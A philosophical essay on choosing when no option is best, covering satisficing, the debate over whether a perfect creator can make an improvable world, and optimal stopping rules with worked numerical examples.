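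Muñoz's definition, which compares each option with the whole menu, correctly identifies which acts on the dial go beyond duty, but it doesn't supply a starting point for measuring how far they go. Smith considers using total costs and benefits instead, and finds that this gives the wrong answer even in finite cases. Suppose two people each do 100 units of good and end up with a welfare of −50. The first could permissibly have had 25 instead, and the second 0. Their total costs and benefits are the same, but Smith judges that the first went further beyond duty because she gave up 75 units of welfare, while the second gave up only 50.

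Smith makes a similar comparison between two infinite menus. The settings on one dial go down towards 0 and those on the other go down only towards 0.3, but neither dial can be set to its endpoint. A setting of 0.5 causes everyone involved the same amount of pain on either dial. Smith thinks choosing 0.5 is more praiseworthy on the first dial, because the person could have chosen a much lower setting.

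As a remedy, she suggests measuring from the value that the worst permissible options approach, even if none of them reaches it. In her example, a day of pain makes the person setting the dial 10 units worse off and Ingrid 20 units worse off. Compared with the lower limit, a setting of 0.5 on the first dial leaves the person 5 units worse off and Ingrid 20 units better off. On the second dial, the figures are 2 and 8.

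Smith concludes that we may need different accounts for finite and infinite cases, but the measure she suggests could work for both, because the lower limit in a finite menu is the lowest value. The measure would fail if the limit were infinite. Suppose someone could either help a stranger or name any number of good days for herself, and that naming any number would be permissible. There would be no finite limit to what she gave up by helping, so helping for an hour would count as just as great a sacrifice as helping for a lifetime.

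### The same positions in a cycle

Killoren's argument doesn't apply to the tenant with three flats. Only flat A beats flat B, and she has a reason against taking A, because C beats it. So she does have a reason against doing better than B. Ranking her choices as more or less rational doesn't help either, since A would be more rational than B, B than C, and C than A.

Lewis stated his rule for transitive rankings, but we can also apply it to the flats. The flats at least as good as B are A and B, so she ought not to take C. By the same reasoning, she ought not to take A, and she ought not to take B. Like Jen with her $400, she can obey any two of these duties but not all three. Someone naming a number, by contrast, can always obey any finite number of such duties together.

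Picking suits the tenant's choice much better than it suits naming a number. Each of her three flats is better than one of the others and worse than the other, so none is worse than every alternative, as the number 1 is. We can therefore say that she may take any flat without having to explain why a worst one is excluded.

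## Is it enough to choose something good enough?

To *satisfice* is to choose an option because it is good enough, whether or not a better one is available. Satisficing seems to suit someone naming a number, since she could stop without claiming that her number is the best. But philosophers use the word for two different practices, and the better-known one doesn't fit her case.

### Saving effort and turning down more

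The economist Herbert Simon brought satisficing into economics in the 1950s. *We Are Optimizers*, an essay on the debate that followed, summarizes his 1955 complaint that finding the option with the highest expected payoff requires probabilities that people don't have and calculations too complex for real decisions. Someone selling a house can instead decide what price would satisfy her and accept the first offer that reaches it.

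Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing as a rule about when to stop searching. A diner who satisfices in a cafeteria takes the first meal she finds that is nutritious and tasty enough. A diner who optimizes looks at every meal, or keeps looking until it isn't worth the time. But for something like toothpaste, even working out exactly when to stop looking isn't worth the time. A person who wants her life as a whole to go as well as possible will therefore settle for good enough in many parts of it.

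Search costs can give a house seller a reason to accept a good enough offer instead of waiting for a better one. This kind of satisficing serves a larger aim of doing as well as possible. The immortal in Omega's game has no search costs, so he doesn't have this reason to stop.

Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, defends a stronger kind of satisficing. Simon had written that a firm with several known alternatives above its target will choose the best of them. Slote thinks a person can reasonably turn down the better option even when it is readily available. Someone who has had a good lunch may decline a free chocolate bar that she would enjoy, because she is fine as she is. A fairy-tale hero with a single wish may ask for just enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. He knows that more money would make him better off, but he doesn't want it, and he isn't worried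 that a larger wish would offend anyone or that great wealth would corrupt him.

The hero is in nearly the same position as someone naming a number. Slote remarks in a note that a person who can wish for any sum, but isn't sure how much he would benefit from more, must satisfice unless he can explicitly wish for his own greatest well-being. Even that wish wouldn't help someone whose life gets better with every extra good day, because her well-being has no maximum.

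### Why take less when more is free?

The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that the hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth, since it is good enough, but no reason to choose it *over* great wealth. Schmidtz makes the same point about a seller who receives two offers at once, of $200,000 and $210,000. Because both are satisfactory, that gives the seller no reason to prefer the lower offer, and the extra $10,000 is a reason to take the higher one.

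Slote replies that a moderate person has a reason to turn down great wealth, because it is far more than she needs. He also denies that she must be weak-willed. She can admit that the result of her choice is less good for her without admitting that she chose badly, just as someone who sacrifices her own interests for others can think she did the right thing. But he doesn't think a seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 should refuse the higher one, since she might need the extra money some day.

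Slote and Schmidtz disagree more sharply about a seller who has one satisfactory offer and could wait a few days, without risk, for a better one. Slote thinks the seller may reasonably accept at once. Schmidtz suspects that this seems reasonable only because waiting is risky in real life, and that we keep that intuition even when told there is no risk.

A seller with two offers can meet the objection by taking the higher one, $210,000, because there is no better offer she could have taken. Someone who can name any number can't meet it by changing her choice. If she should name two million instead of one million because she could have the larger amount at no extra cost, then she should name three million instead of two million for the same reason. So if the objection shows that naming a million is irrational, it shows the same about every other number.

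Schmidtz's own view faces the same difficulty with EverBetter Wine. He holds that a choice is rational only if the chooser didn't recognize clearly better reasons for an alternative. The wine's immortal owner always recognizes better reasons for waiting another day. Yet Schmidtz thinks a rational person would drink it at some point, perhaps by deciding to do so within the year and then picking New Year's Eve. Picking a date is rational because it is better than never drinking the wine, although nothing justifies that particular date.

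That explains why she shouldn't wait for ever, but not why she should wait at all, since opening the bottle on the first evening is also picking a date. To rule out the first evening, she needs a standard for how good the wine must be.

### Three thresholds

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka (2014) distinguishes two standards for being good enough. On the absolute standard, an outcome is good enough if it reaches some fixed level. On the comparative standard, it must be reasonably close to the best outcome the agent could bring about. If there is no best outcome, we can measure closeness to the supremum instead, either as a share of it or a distance from it. The table shows which numbers someone may name under each threshold, for three ways of valuing the number n.

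| Threshold | Values 1 − 1/n | Values 50 − 50/n | Values n |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed level of 0.9 | 10 or more | 2 or more | 1 or more |
| 99 per cent of the supremum | 100 or more | 100 or more | Undefined |
| Within 0.01 of the supremum | 100 or more | 5,000 or more | Undefined |

In the middle column, the stakes are fifty times as large. Someone who only has to reach 99 per cent of the supremum may still name 100, but she now falls short by half a unit instead of a hundredth. To stay within 0.01 of the supremum, she must name at least 5,000.

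Hurka's objection to the comparative standard suggests that the distance is what matters. He thinks that if we could relieve all of someone's intense pain without giving anything up, it would be wrong to relieve only some reasonable percentage. Suppose instead that we could relieve any percentage of the pain below 100. We would still care how much pain was left, and 1 per cent of a terrible pain may be a lot.

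A share also depends on where the scale starts. If we add 100 to each of the values 1 − 1/n, then even naming 1 secures more than 99 per cent of the supremum. Hurka avoids this by measuring the share of the largest possible *improvement* on the present situation.

When naming n is worth n, the values have no finite supremum, so only the fixed level still makes sense. A fixed level doesn't even require a numerical scale, since "at least as good as 30,000 good days" picks out the same options however we measure their value.

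Any fixed level can be reached when the values grow without limit, but it may be unreachable when they are bounded. If the values are 1 − 1/n and the level is 1, no number is good enough. Hurka says that on the absolute standard, an agent who can't reach the level must do everything he can to improve the situation. In this case he could always do more, so the original problem returns.

### What could justify the level?

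For Slote, what counts as enough depends on what a person needs to be satisfied. He assumes that she has a reasonable sense of when she has enough, because someone can be content with far too little, and someone who will settle only for a very high level of satisfaction isn't moderate. Schmidtz knows of no precise way to say what "good enough" means, and observes that people's standards tend to rise with their expectations. An offer of any number at all sets no level at which those expectations would stop rising.

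Hurka thinks a fixed level suits some goods better than others. It suits contentment, since nobody has a duty to fetch a chocolate bar for someone who is already content. But it doesn't suit achievement, because a Bach or an Einstein could pass any ordinary level with little effort, and it would be strange if the duty to develop one's talents ended there for the most talented people.

Even for contentment, this reasoning doesn't carry over easily to choosing a number of good days. The person who declines the chocolate bar remains content without it, but someone who names 30,000 days, or about 82 years, gives up whole days of contentment that she could have had.

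A "good enough" level is even harder to defend in Christoph Fehige's example, where John saves as many people from starvation as the number he says. If he says "a billion", the next person he could have helped is someone who is starving rather than someone who already has enough.

We might try to decide what is good enough by how much the act burdens the agent. *When Enough Is Not Enough Satisficing and Moral Efficiency* rejects both Slote's threshold on utility and Richard Chappell's threshold on how burdensome an act is, and proposes instead that the ratio of utility to burden should be high enough. Burdens could limit what we ask of a donor who has to give up her own money. But they don't give John a place to stop, because saying a larger number is no more burdensome than saying a smaller one. If speaking doesn't burden him at all, the ratio is undefined.

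### Wanting enough and wanting as much as possible

Two people could both name a million days for different reasons. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker counts someone as a satisficer only if she aims at a certain amount of a good purely for its own sake, and not at as much as she can get. Another person may want as much as she can get but take less because of something else she cares about (a "countervailing consideration"), such as not violating anyone's rights. Tucker calls this *motivated submaximization*. Both people know exactly what their options are and how they rank.

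A cap on the offer could show the difference. If two million were the largest number allowed, the satisficer might still name a million, while the other person would name two million unless she had some further reason to take less.

Tucker argues that the usual defences of satisficing really support motivated submaximization, and lists the lack of a best option among the widely accepted reasons for it. But this reason doesn't fit Tucker's own account very well, because the account requires a countervailing consideration to be at least partly independent of the good that ranks the options, and not to justify choosing the better option as well. Someone's right not to be harmed can meet both conditions, but the lack of a best number follows from the ranking itself and supports naming two million as much as naming a million.

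It seems more accurate to say that when there is no best option, the chooser isn't required to take the best. But by that reasoning naming 1 would be excused too, so this can't replace a threshold.

Tucker also explains how a threshold could work. Some reasons *require* an act, so ignoring them is wrong unless something outweighs them. Others only *justify* an act, so a person may act on them or not. Tucker suggests that the advantage of a better option requires us to take it when the alternative isn't good enough, but only justifies taking it when the alternative is good enough. If the threshold is 30,000 days, someone must not name 29,999, but she may name 30,000 even though she could have named 30,001.

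This also answers the objection that a satisficer has no reason to reject the better option. Her reason for naming 30,000 is that it brings 30,000 good days. Naming 30,001 would also bring those days, but on this view the same reason can justify either choice, as it does when two options are equally good.

If Tucker's suggestion is right, Killoren's argument that Jove must do wrong fails. Killoren assumes that a very strong reason with nothing against it always creates an obligation, and that would be false once a world was good enough, as some defenders of a perfect creator maintain. Tucker doesn't claim to have shown that the suggestion is right, only that the three main objections to satisficing don't refute it. The critics haven't shown that merely justifying reasons are impossible, and Tucker leaves a positive argument for satisficing for later work.

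### Are satisficers optimizers after all?

According to *We Are Optimizers*, whatever makes a satisficer's choice reasonable also makes it best. The essay reworks an example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who was on holiday on the Italian Riviera and turned down a chance to go to Rome, where she would have been happier. Suppose she has seven days left, each worth 10 on the Riviera and 12 in Rome. The journey takes a day, and the hassle subtracts 2. Going to Rome is then worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, the same as staying, so she isn't turning down anything better.

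According to the essay, if she stays because she values moderation, then moderation is a further value on the side of staying. Slote compares this kind of argument with the old one that everyone is selfish because even a person who dies for others does what she most wants. He thinks both rest on confusing what someone wants with what is good for her.

If a person gave weight to moderation, some number of good days could be best for her, but her values would then differ from those of Slote's satisficer, who still thinks that more good days would be better for her.

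In a separate argument, the essay considers a seller who receives an endless series of offers, each 20 per cent higher than the last. It argues that since no offer is best, the offers are relatively equal, so the seller is optimizing wherever she stops.

However, the offers are alike only in that each is followed by a better one. If the first is $100,000, the tenth is about $516,000. A seller who takes the first could have had more than five times as much, so it would be misleading to say that she did as well as she could.

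### The satisficer who produces nothing

Another difficulty arises when the choice comes in stages. In an example from Vallentyne, an agent can produce one unit of value at time 1 or postpone. At time 2 she can produce two units or postpone, and so on. Once she produces something, nobody can produce any more. An agent who tries to maximize will postpone every time and produce nothing.

Suppose 100 units are good enough. At time 100, a satisficer may produce 100 units. But she may also postpone, because she will then be able to produce 101, which is more than enough. At time 101 she may postpone again for the same reason, and so on forever. Each decision to postpone is permissible, but if she always postpones, she produces nothing, which is not good enough.

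Vallentyne proposes judging whole strategies. Producing at time 100 or any later time is a satisfactory strategy, but never producing is unsatisfactory and therefore impermissible. He thinks this is probably the only way to avoid the problem, but notes that it makes whether an act is permissible depend on the consequences of following a rule, not directly on the consequences of the act.

The drawback is that if she has adopted the strategy of producing at time 100, she must produce 100 units then, although producing 101 at the next step would do more good and would also have been a permissible strategy. If she may switch strategies whenever another one is satisfactory, she can go on switching for ever, as Eve could under Meacham's rule. Vallentyne also allows the agent to die and someone else to take her place, so a person might have to follow a strategy that somebody else adopted.

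The argument for postponing relies on what someone *could* produce later. Another possible solution is to judge each act by what will actually follow. At time 100, the agent may then postpone only if somebody will in fact produce at least 100 units. If everyone always postpones, each postponement from time 100 onwards is wrong, because it gives up a satisfactory result and leads to nothing. However, an agent would need to know what she or her successors will do, possibly far in the future, to know whether she may postpone.

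### Having enough of two things

Tenenbaum's *Acting and satisficing* poses a dilemma for most defences of satisficing. If being good enough always makes a choice permissible, a shopper may pick the worse of two ice creams at the same price, which seems absurd. If being good enough makes a choice permissible only in special circumstances, such as when a longer search would cause anxiety, a maximizer can count the anxiety against searching longer and reach the same verdict.

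His own defence starts from people's imprecise, long-term aims. Suppose a woman wants to run a marathon and also loves singing. At any moment she would rather sing for another second than go out for a run, and one second makes no noticeable difference to her training. But if she always acts on this preference, she will never run the marathon, which she wants more than any amount of singing. There may be no second at which she goes wrong, or at least none that she could identify.

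Tenenbaum therefore judges her in two ways. At each moment, she may either do what she most prefers or go for a run. Over the whole period, she must run often enough. He argues that there is no precise number of runs that counts as enough, and no greatest amount of singing compatible with the marathon. Even someone with unlimited powers of calculation could only aim to sing enough and train enough.

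This defence suits Donald better than it suits someone naming a number. Suppose Donald's aim is to spend a good long time in Heaven. Each deal he accepts leaves that possible, but accepting all of them makes it impossible, so he has to refuse at some point even though he doesn't have to refuse any particular deal. Arntzenius and colleagues would object that this requirement applies only to the whole series. For someone naming a number, choosing a larger one doesn't threaten any other aim, so Tenenbaum's argument gives her no reason to think a million days are enough.

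### Why a value threshold fails in a cycle

Tenenbaum accepts that the runner's preferences are not transitive. If each extra second of singing is an improvement, but training enough is better than never training, her options form a cycle with many steps. He therefore doesn't define "good enough" as a level of utility.

The three flats show why such a level doesn't work. If one option is good enough, anything better must be good enough too. So if flat A is good enough, C is too, because it beats A, and so is B, because it beats C. A threshold on value must therefore admit all three flats or none.

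The tenant can't use one of the flats as her standard either. If "good enough" meant at least as good as B, then A would qualify and C wouldn't, even though C is better than A. *We Are Optimizers* compares this to height, where "20 cm" would make no sense if something that tall were taller than 15 cm but not taller than 10 cm.

She could instead set separate standards for the things she cares about. Suppose only A and B are cheap enough, and only B and C are large enough. She can take B because it meets both standards, even though A beats it. If two of the flats met all her standards, she could take the better one, since two flats can't form a cycle. Under Tenenbaum's similar rule, she would choose an option that achieves one aim acceptably without preventing the others from turning out acceptably.

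## What does the debate about a creator with no best world show?

Many theologians describe God as perfectly good and perfectly rational, which someone who names a good enough number of days needn't be. This is why philosophers of religion have studied endless improvement so closely. If every world God could create is worse than another he could create, he could have improved on whatever he creates, and it is hard to see how a perfect being could leave room for improvement.

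In this debate, a *world* is a complete way for reality to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom*, the dominant view among analytic philosophers of religion is apparently that there is an endless series of better and better worlds. Kraay (2005), in *William L. Rowe's A Priori Argument for Atheism*, quotes Richard Swinburne giving one reason for this view. Swinburne argues that any world, however good, could be made better by adding a few more people who would enjoy living in it, far enough away not to disturb the others.

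Kraay later proposed that there is a best possible world, a collection of all the universes worth creating and no others. *In Defense of No Best World* (Rubio 2019) argues in reply that there could always be further universes that differ only trivially from those in the collection, so no collection contains them all. The arguments below assume that no world is best.

### Rowe's argument

The philosopher William Rowe argued that if no world is best, there can't be a perfect creator. His argument relies on a principle that van Inwagen (2024) quotes and rejects in *Improvable Creations*: if an omniscient being creates a world when it could have created a better one, then a morally better being is possible. If no world is best, every creator could have created a better world, so a morally better being is always possible. But no being could be morally better than a perfect one. God couldn't avoid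 this problem by creating nothing, because a world containing only God would still exist, and other worlds would be better.

Kraay divides Rowe's principle into two claims, each of which holds other things being equal:

- If the result of a creator's act could have been better, then the act could have been better.
- If the act could have been better, then the creator could have been better.

Thomas Morris objected that failing to do one's best is a flaw only if doing one's best is possible. Kraay points out that this doesn't quite answer Rowe's argument. Rowe faults God for doing less well than he could have, rather than for failing to create the best world, and God could have done better whatever world he created. Killoren's argument that Jove must do wrong has the same structure.

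Rowe admitted that he was far from proving his principle, but he supported it by arguing that a being who knowingly does something less good than it could do falls short of the best possible being. *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds* (2006) finds the phrase "do something less good" ambiguous. It could mean producing a worse result or acting less well, and when luck affects the result, a better act can produce a worse one.

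### Jove and his rivals

In *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994) describe a creator, Jove, who makes a world that could be better. They think Jove himself could still be unsurpassable. He first sets aside the unacceptable worlds, such as those in which some people's lives aren't worth living. He numbers the others 1, 2, 3 and so on, from worst to best, and builds a device that picks one at random. The device picks world 777.

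The Howard-Snyders then look for a morally better creator. Someone who created nothing wouldn't be better, since an empty world is no better than one full of happy people. Juno uses a device identical to Jove's and gets world 999. Her world is better than his, but only by luck, and luck doesn't make her a better person. Thor chooses world 888 himself because it is better than world 777. But if that is a good enough reason to reject 777, he also has a good enough reason to reject 888 and every world after it, so he would end up creating nothing.

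A creator who tried to improve the random choice would face the same problem. If he had enough reason to discard some of the worse acceptable worlds before using the device, he would have enough reason to discard more. The Howard-Snyders finally admit that Jove never needed the device, because picking world 777 himself wouldn't have reflected badly on him.

Rowe replied that Thor has a higher standard than Jove, since Jove would accept world 777 and Thor would accept nothing below 888. That seems to make Thor the better being, and a creator with a still higher standard would be better than Thor.

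*The Real Problem of No Best World* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, 1996) responds that Thor is no better than Jove if he draws the line at 888 arbitrarily. If he has a reason, it must count against world 887 but not against world 888. The fact that a better world is available counts against both. A ban on worlds with pointless suffering might exclude 887 and allow 888, but Jove could adopt that ban too. If there are only finitely many such principles, we can suppose that Jove already uses the most demanding one, so Thor can't have a higher standard. The Howard-Snyders see no reason to think there are infinitely many.

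Kraay suggests that if worlds get better without limit as more people enjoy living in them, there is an endless series of possible standards, such as at least a billion of these people or at least two billion. Choosing any one standard requires a reason that doesn't equally support the next. A rule that permits someone to name k good days but not k − 1 has the same difficulty.

Kraay also describes a creator, Odin, who surpasses Jove even if they share the highest possible standard for acceptable worlds. Odin takes the number that Jove's device picks, adds one, and creates that world. Unlike Juno, he doesn't depend on luck to do better than Jove. Someone else could surpass Odin by adding two, so Odin isn't perfect either, but Kraay's argument only requires him to be better than Jove.

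Odin's advantage could be much larger. Jove's device can't give every world the same chance, for the same reason that no method can pick a whole number with every number equally likely. So there must be some number that the device's result is 99 per cent certain not to exceed, and a creator could add a trillion times that number to every result.

The Howard-Snyders could reply that Odin's reason for adding one is equally a reason for adding two, so he shows no better character by stopping at one. But Odin's case does show that Jove's innocence can't rest on luck alone, because Jove chose a procedure when he knew that another would certainly do better. A defender of Jove must claim that such a choice can be faultless when no procedure is best, which Rowe denies.

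### The perfect mother

van Inwagen thinks Rowe's principle has an obvious exception. It is plausible that God can't do less good than he could if some available result is at least as good as every other. But if no result is best, then whatever God does, he could have done more good.

Van Inwagen describes Susan, a perfect mother, to show that a perfect agent could be in this position. The Devil tells her to choose the probability that her son will come to a bad end, which must be greater than 0. Whatever she picks, she could have picked a smaller one, but van Inwagen thinks this is irrelevant to whether she is a perfect mother.

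One could object that extremely small differences in probability don't matter. So in a second version, the Devil has multiplied the danger to her son by an enormous number that Susan doesn't know. She may name any number n, and he will divide the danger by n. A larger number is always better, so she still has no best choice. According to van Inwagen, her perfection depends on what she is like in herself, not on whether there is a best number to name.

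The example makes it plausible that a perfect agent can choose an option when a better one is available. But it doesn't show that her choice is irrelevant to her perfection. If Susan named 1, her son would remain in all the danger the Devil had added. We would doubt that she was a perfect mother, because her choice would suggest she didn't care enough about him. So she still seems to need a standard for how large a number to name.

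Susan's case is also bounded, because she can make the danger as small as she likes by choosing a large enough number. But if a creator's possible worlds improve without limit, any world the creator chooses is far worse than some other.

### Is a permissible choice good enough for God?

Several replies to Rowe rely on satisficing. Bruce Langtry, for example, thinks that someone offered any finite number of good days should choose a number that is good enough, and that God may choose a world in the same way.

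In *Can God Satisfice?*, Kraay (2013) doubts that the usual reasons for satisficing apply to God. Simon's reasons depend on limits to knowledge and computing power, and God has no such limits. Slote appeals to moderation, but it would be odd to praise God's moderation for creating a far worse world than he could have created without giving anything up. Even the human cases are controversial. Roy Sorensen holds that the immortal owner of EverBetter Wine has no permissible choice.

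Kraay's most important objection is that a permissible choice might still be imperfect. He discusses Slote's example of a fountain of youth whose rays give more life and happiness to people who stand closer, but which has no closest place to stand. Slote thinks that standing at some distances is rationally permissible, although less than ideally rational. If so, someone who stands there does nothing irrational, but a more rational person is possible. If the same were true of God, Rowe's argument would succeed.

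Kraay (2021), in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, considers Tucker's alternative, in which God aims at as much good as possible but settles for less because no world is best. Kraay replies that an omniscient being would hardly aim to maximize something he knows has no maximum. He also argues that the suggestion begs the question, because the lack of a best world is the right kind of reason to settle for less only if it justifies a perfect being in creating an improvable world, and Rowe denies that anything could.

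These objections show that analogies with human choices don't refute Rowe, but they don't establish his principle. Kraay (2005) concludes that it needs more defence than Rowe gives it. Much less is at stake for the person naming a number of days, because she can accept that a more rational person is possible and still defend her choice as permissible.

### Rubio's proof that no world is possible

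Rubio argues that a perfect creator can't use a threshold at all. Between worlds, any better one dominates any worse one. The proof uses three norms:

- **Nothing below the impermissible:** if an impermissible option dominates another option, the other is impermissible too.
- **No worst:** if every other available option dominates an option, that option is impermissible, unless it is the only one.
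- **Sen's condition α:** removing options from a menu doesn't make a permissible option impermissible.

Rubio adds the premise that God, as a perfect being, is rational and moral by nature and so can't do anything impermissible. God also exists in every possible world and creates everything else that exists, so any world God isn't permitted to create is impossible and therefore not an available option.

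Suppose the possible worlds come in levels of goodness, one for each whole number, positive or negative, and God may not create a world at level 9. By the first norm, he may not create any world below level 9 either. All these worlds are then impossible, and level 10 is the worst level available. The second norm forbids God to create a world at level 10, so those worlds are impossible too. The same reasoning rules out level 11 and every level above it, which leaves no possible worlds. But there is a world, so something in the argument must be wrong.

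We can also prove this without going through the levels one by one. Suppose there were a lowest level that God may choose. Everything below it would be impossible, so it would also be the lowest available level, and the second norm would forbid it. Therefore, there is no lowest permissible level. By the first norm, if a level is permissible, so is every higher level. So either every level is permissible or none is.

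Rubio concludes that God may create any world, however bad. This agrees with Marilyn McCord Adams, who held that God is too great to belong to the network of rights and duties that binds creatures together. On this view, God can have reasons for what he creates, but none of them obliges him.

This version of the proof requires the values of worlds to come in separate steps. Suppose instead that a world's value could be any number, and that God may create exactly those worlds worth more than 0. None of these worlds is the worst, since for any world worth v there is another worth v/2. The second norm therefore forbids nothing, and the threshold stays at 0. Rubio's second version, which he credits to David Black, uses Sen's condition to cover this case.

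### What the proof implies for ordinary agents

Suppose someone can name any whole number of good days from 1 upwards, but naming fewer than 10 is impermissible. She can still name 9, although she shouldn't, so 10 isn't her worst available option and the second norm doesn't forbid it. Her threshold can therefore stay fixed at 10 and satisfy the first two norms.

The argument that God's threshold moves therefore depends on the premise that God can't do anything impermissible. It doesn't require God to exist necessarily. Rubio notes that a similar argument applies to a God who might not have existed, as long as he is rational and moral by nature.

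A human being could get into a similar position by binding herself. If she made herself unable to name any number below 10, then 10 would become her worst option, and the second norm would forbid it. If she then made herself unable to name 10, the norm would forbid 11. She can avoid this by not naming the lower numbers while remaining able to name them.

The second version of Rubio's proof applies to her even without the premise about God. On a menu containing only 1,000 and the numbers above it, 1,000 is the worst option, so the second norm forbids her to name it. If she were permitted to name 1,000 on the full menu, then by Sen's condition she would also be permitted to name it on the smaller menu. So she may not name 1,000 on the full menu, and the same argument rules out every other number.

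However, the two norms are much stronger together than either is alone, because together they forbid every dominated option. Suppose y dominates x. On a menu containing only x and y, x is the worst option and so is impermissible. By Sen's condition, x is then impermissible on every menu that includes both. Rubio himself points out that forbidding every dominated option leads Eve to take the whole apple. Anyone who thinks a person may name some number must therefore reject or restrict at least one of the norms. Keeping both means accepting the dilemma view, on which every choice is wrong.

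Rubio defends the ban on the worst option by distinguishing reasons based on how good an option is in itself from reasons based on how it compares with the alternatives. A worst option has the least support from its own goodness and none from comparison, since it isn't better than anything. This shows that every other option has more in its favour, but not that the worst option has too little. If someone had to choose between 30,000 good days and some larger number of them, a satisficer could say that 30,000 was still enough.

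Giving up Sen's condition instead has a stranger result. Suppose someone is permitted to name 10 when the menu starts at 1, but not when it starts at 10. Removing the numbers from 1 to 9 would then make 10 impermissible, even though she shouldn't have chosen any of the removed numbers and naming 10 would get her as much as before.

Rubio also objects that a fixed threshold gives no guidance when it lies just out of reach. For example, $77 might be good enough, but a satisficer can write herself a cheque only for amounts below $77. She could instead allow herself any amount within a cent of the supremum. This rule satisfies Sen's condition because removing options never raises the supremum, so any remaining amount that was close enough before still is. The rule sometimes permits the worst option. If only $76.995 and $76.999 were left, she could take either, but the worse choice would cost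 her less than half a cent.

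## When does a stopping rule settle the choice?

A house seller who accepts the first offer above some price can calculate what that price should be if every day of waiting costs her something. This distinguishes her from someone naming a number of good days, although she too could have held out for slightly more. The mathematical theory of *optimal stopping* deals with such calculations. *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a textbook chapter, traces the theory to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on when a statistician should stop collecting data.

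In a stopping problem, an agent observes a series of events one at a time. After each event, she can either stop and take the current reward or continue. A *stopping rule* determines which she does, based on what she has seen so far. The problem must also include a reward for never stopping, which is no wine for the immortal owner of EverBetter Wine. A rule is optimal if no other rule has a higher expected reward.

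### When an optimal rule exists

Derbazi (2024), in *On a connection between total positivity and Bernoulli stopping problems*, states the standard theorem. An optimal stopping rule exists if two conditions hold:

- **Peak condition:** the expected value of the highest reward ever on offer is finite.
- **Limit condition:** with probability 1, the reward for never stopping is at least the upper limit of the rewards along the way.

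The *upper limit* of a series is the highest value that it keeps returning to, or coming arbitrarily close to, however far we follow it. The upper limit of the series 5, 0, 5, 0, … is 5. If a series settles to a single value, that value is its upper limit.

Unbounded improvement can violate the peak condition. If the reward at step n is n, the rewards have no upper bound. A bad limit option violates the limit condition. Suppose Ms C, who can play the Devil's game once, counts Heaven as 1 and Hell as 0. Her expected reward for playing on day n is n/(n + 1), which never exceeds 1, so the peak condition holds. But the limit condition fails, because these rewards approach 1 while never playing brings 0. Donald's case violates both conditions, because his gains grow without limit and he gets none of them if he never stops.

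To see why the two conditions are enough, let V be the supremum of the expected rewards the agent can still get. She stops as soon as the reward on offer is at least V. Until then, she loses nothing on average by waiting one more step, because the expected value of V at the next step equals V now. But she may never stop. Ms C's V is 1 every day and her reward is always below 1, so she waits forever and gets 0. Under the limit condition, an agent who never stops still gets at least what the rewards were approaching. The peak condition keeps V finite and ensures that no part of the expected reward comes from ever larger rewards with ever smaller probabilities.

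The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent ever stops. If the Devil released everyone who waited forever, both conditions would hold and Ms C's best rule would be never to play. The conditions also aren't necessary for an optimal rule to exist. If every offer is worth 5 and never stopping is worth 0, the limit condition fails, but stopping at once is optimal.

An agent can also know that an optimal rule exists without knowing what it is, as *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) points out. She still has to work out V. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, another chapter of the textbook, notes that this is usually very hard. If each observation can take 10 values, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. Some problems are much easier because growth, risk or cost follows a simple pattern.

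### A growing prize that can be lost

Suppose a company's value grows by $1 million a year, but it has a constant 5 per cent annual rate of collapse, and a collapse would leave its owner with nothing. When should she sell?

Let the value grow at rate β and the company collapse at rate α. The chance that it survives until time t is e^(−αt), so a plan to sell at time t has an expected value of βt × e^(−αt). If she waits a short time s longer, she adds about βs to the price but has a chance of about αs of losing the βt she already has. The expected gain and loss are equal when βs = αs × βt, which gives t = 1/α. She should wait until that time and then sell.

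With these numbers, the owner should sell after 20 years. The company has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long, so at the start her plan is worth about $7.4 million. A plan to sell after 10 years is worth about $6.1 million, and a plan to sell after 40 years about $5.4 million. A larger constant yearly gain would make each plan worth more but wouldn't change the best date. If the value grew in proportion to t³ instead of t, the best time to sell would be after 3/α, or 60 years.

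Both conditions of the theorem hold here. The company's highest value before it collapses is $20 million on average. The company is certain to collapse eventually, so the rewards end at 0, which is also what the owner gets if she never sells.

*Applications. Markov Models*, another chapter of the textbook, solves a similar problem about a burglar who loses everything he has if he is caught. Suppose he has a 90 per cent chance of getting away with each burglary, and takes $1,000 on average. He should retire once he has $9,000, including any savings he started with. Another burglary would then leave him with 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000 on average, so he would have nothing to gain.

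The forum post *An optimal stopping paradox* describes a company like this one. It argues that because growth and risk are constant, the owner faces the same problem at every moment. If she should wait at the start, she should therefore wait for ever, and she will end up with nothing.

The mistake is to treat her problem as the same each year, when she has more and more to lose. After 5 years, waiting another year turns a certain $5 million into an expected $5.7 million. After 20 years, it turns a certain $20 million into an expected amount slightly below $20 million.

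The owner can plan to sell at the best date without binding herself to the plan, because when that date arrives, selling is better than any further delay. The post wrongly assumes that she would have to stick to the plan after it had stopped making sense. Eve, by contrast, always has a reason to take one more piece than she planned. An owner with 50 years to live should still sell after 20, although the post says that a finite lifetime would only make her wait until its end.

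### Double or nothing

The post's reasoning does fit a prize that grows by a constant *proportion*. Suppose someone stakes $1 on a game in which each round doubles her money with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves her with nothing. She can stop after any round. If she has w dollars, one more round gives her an expected 0.6 × 2w = 1.2w, so playing again raises her expected winnings by 20 per cent, however much she has.

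| Rounds planned | Money if she wins them all | Chance of having anything | Expected money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 60% | $1.20 |
| 5 | $32 | 7.8% | $2.49 |
| 10 | $1,024 | 0.6% | $6.19 |
| 20 | $1,048,576 | 0.004% | $38.34 |

Every plan to stop after a fixed number of rounds is worse than a plan to play one more. But if she never stops, then with probability 1 she eventually loses a round and ends up with nothing.

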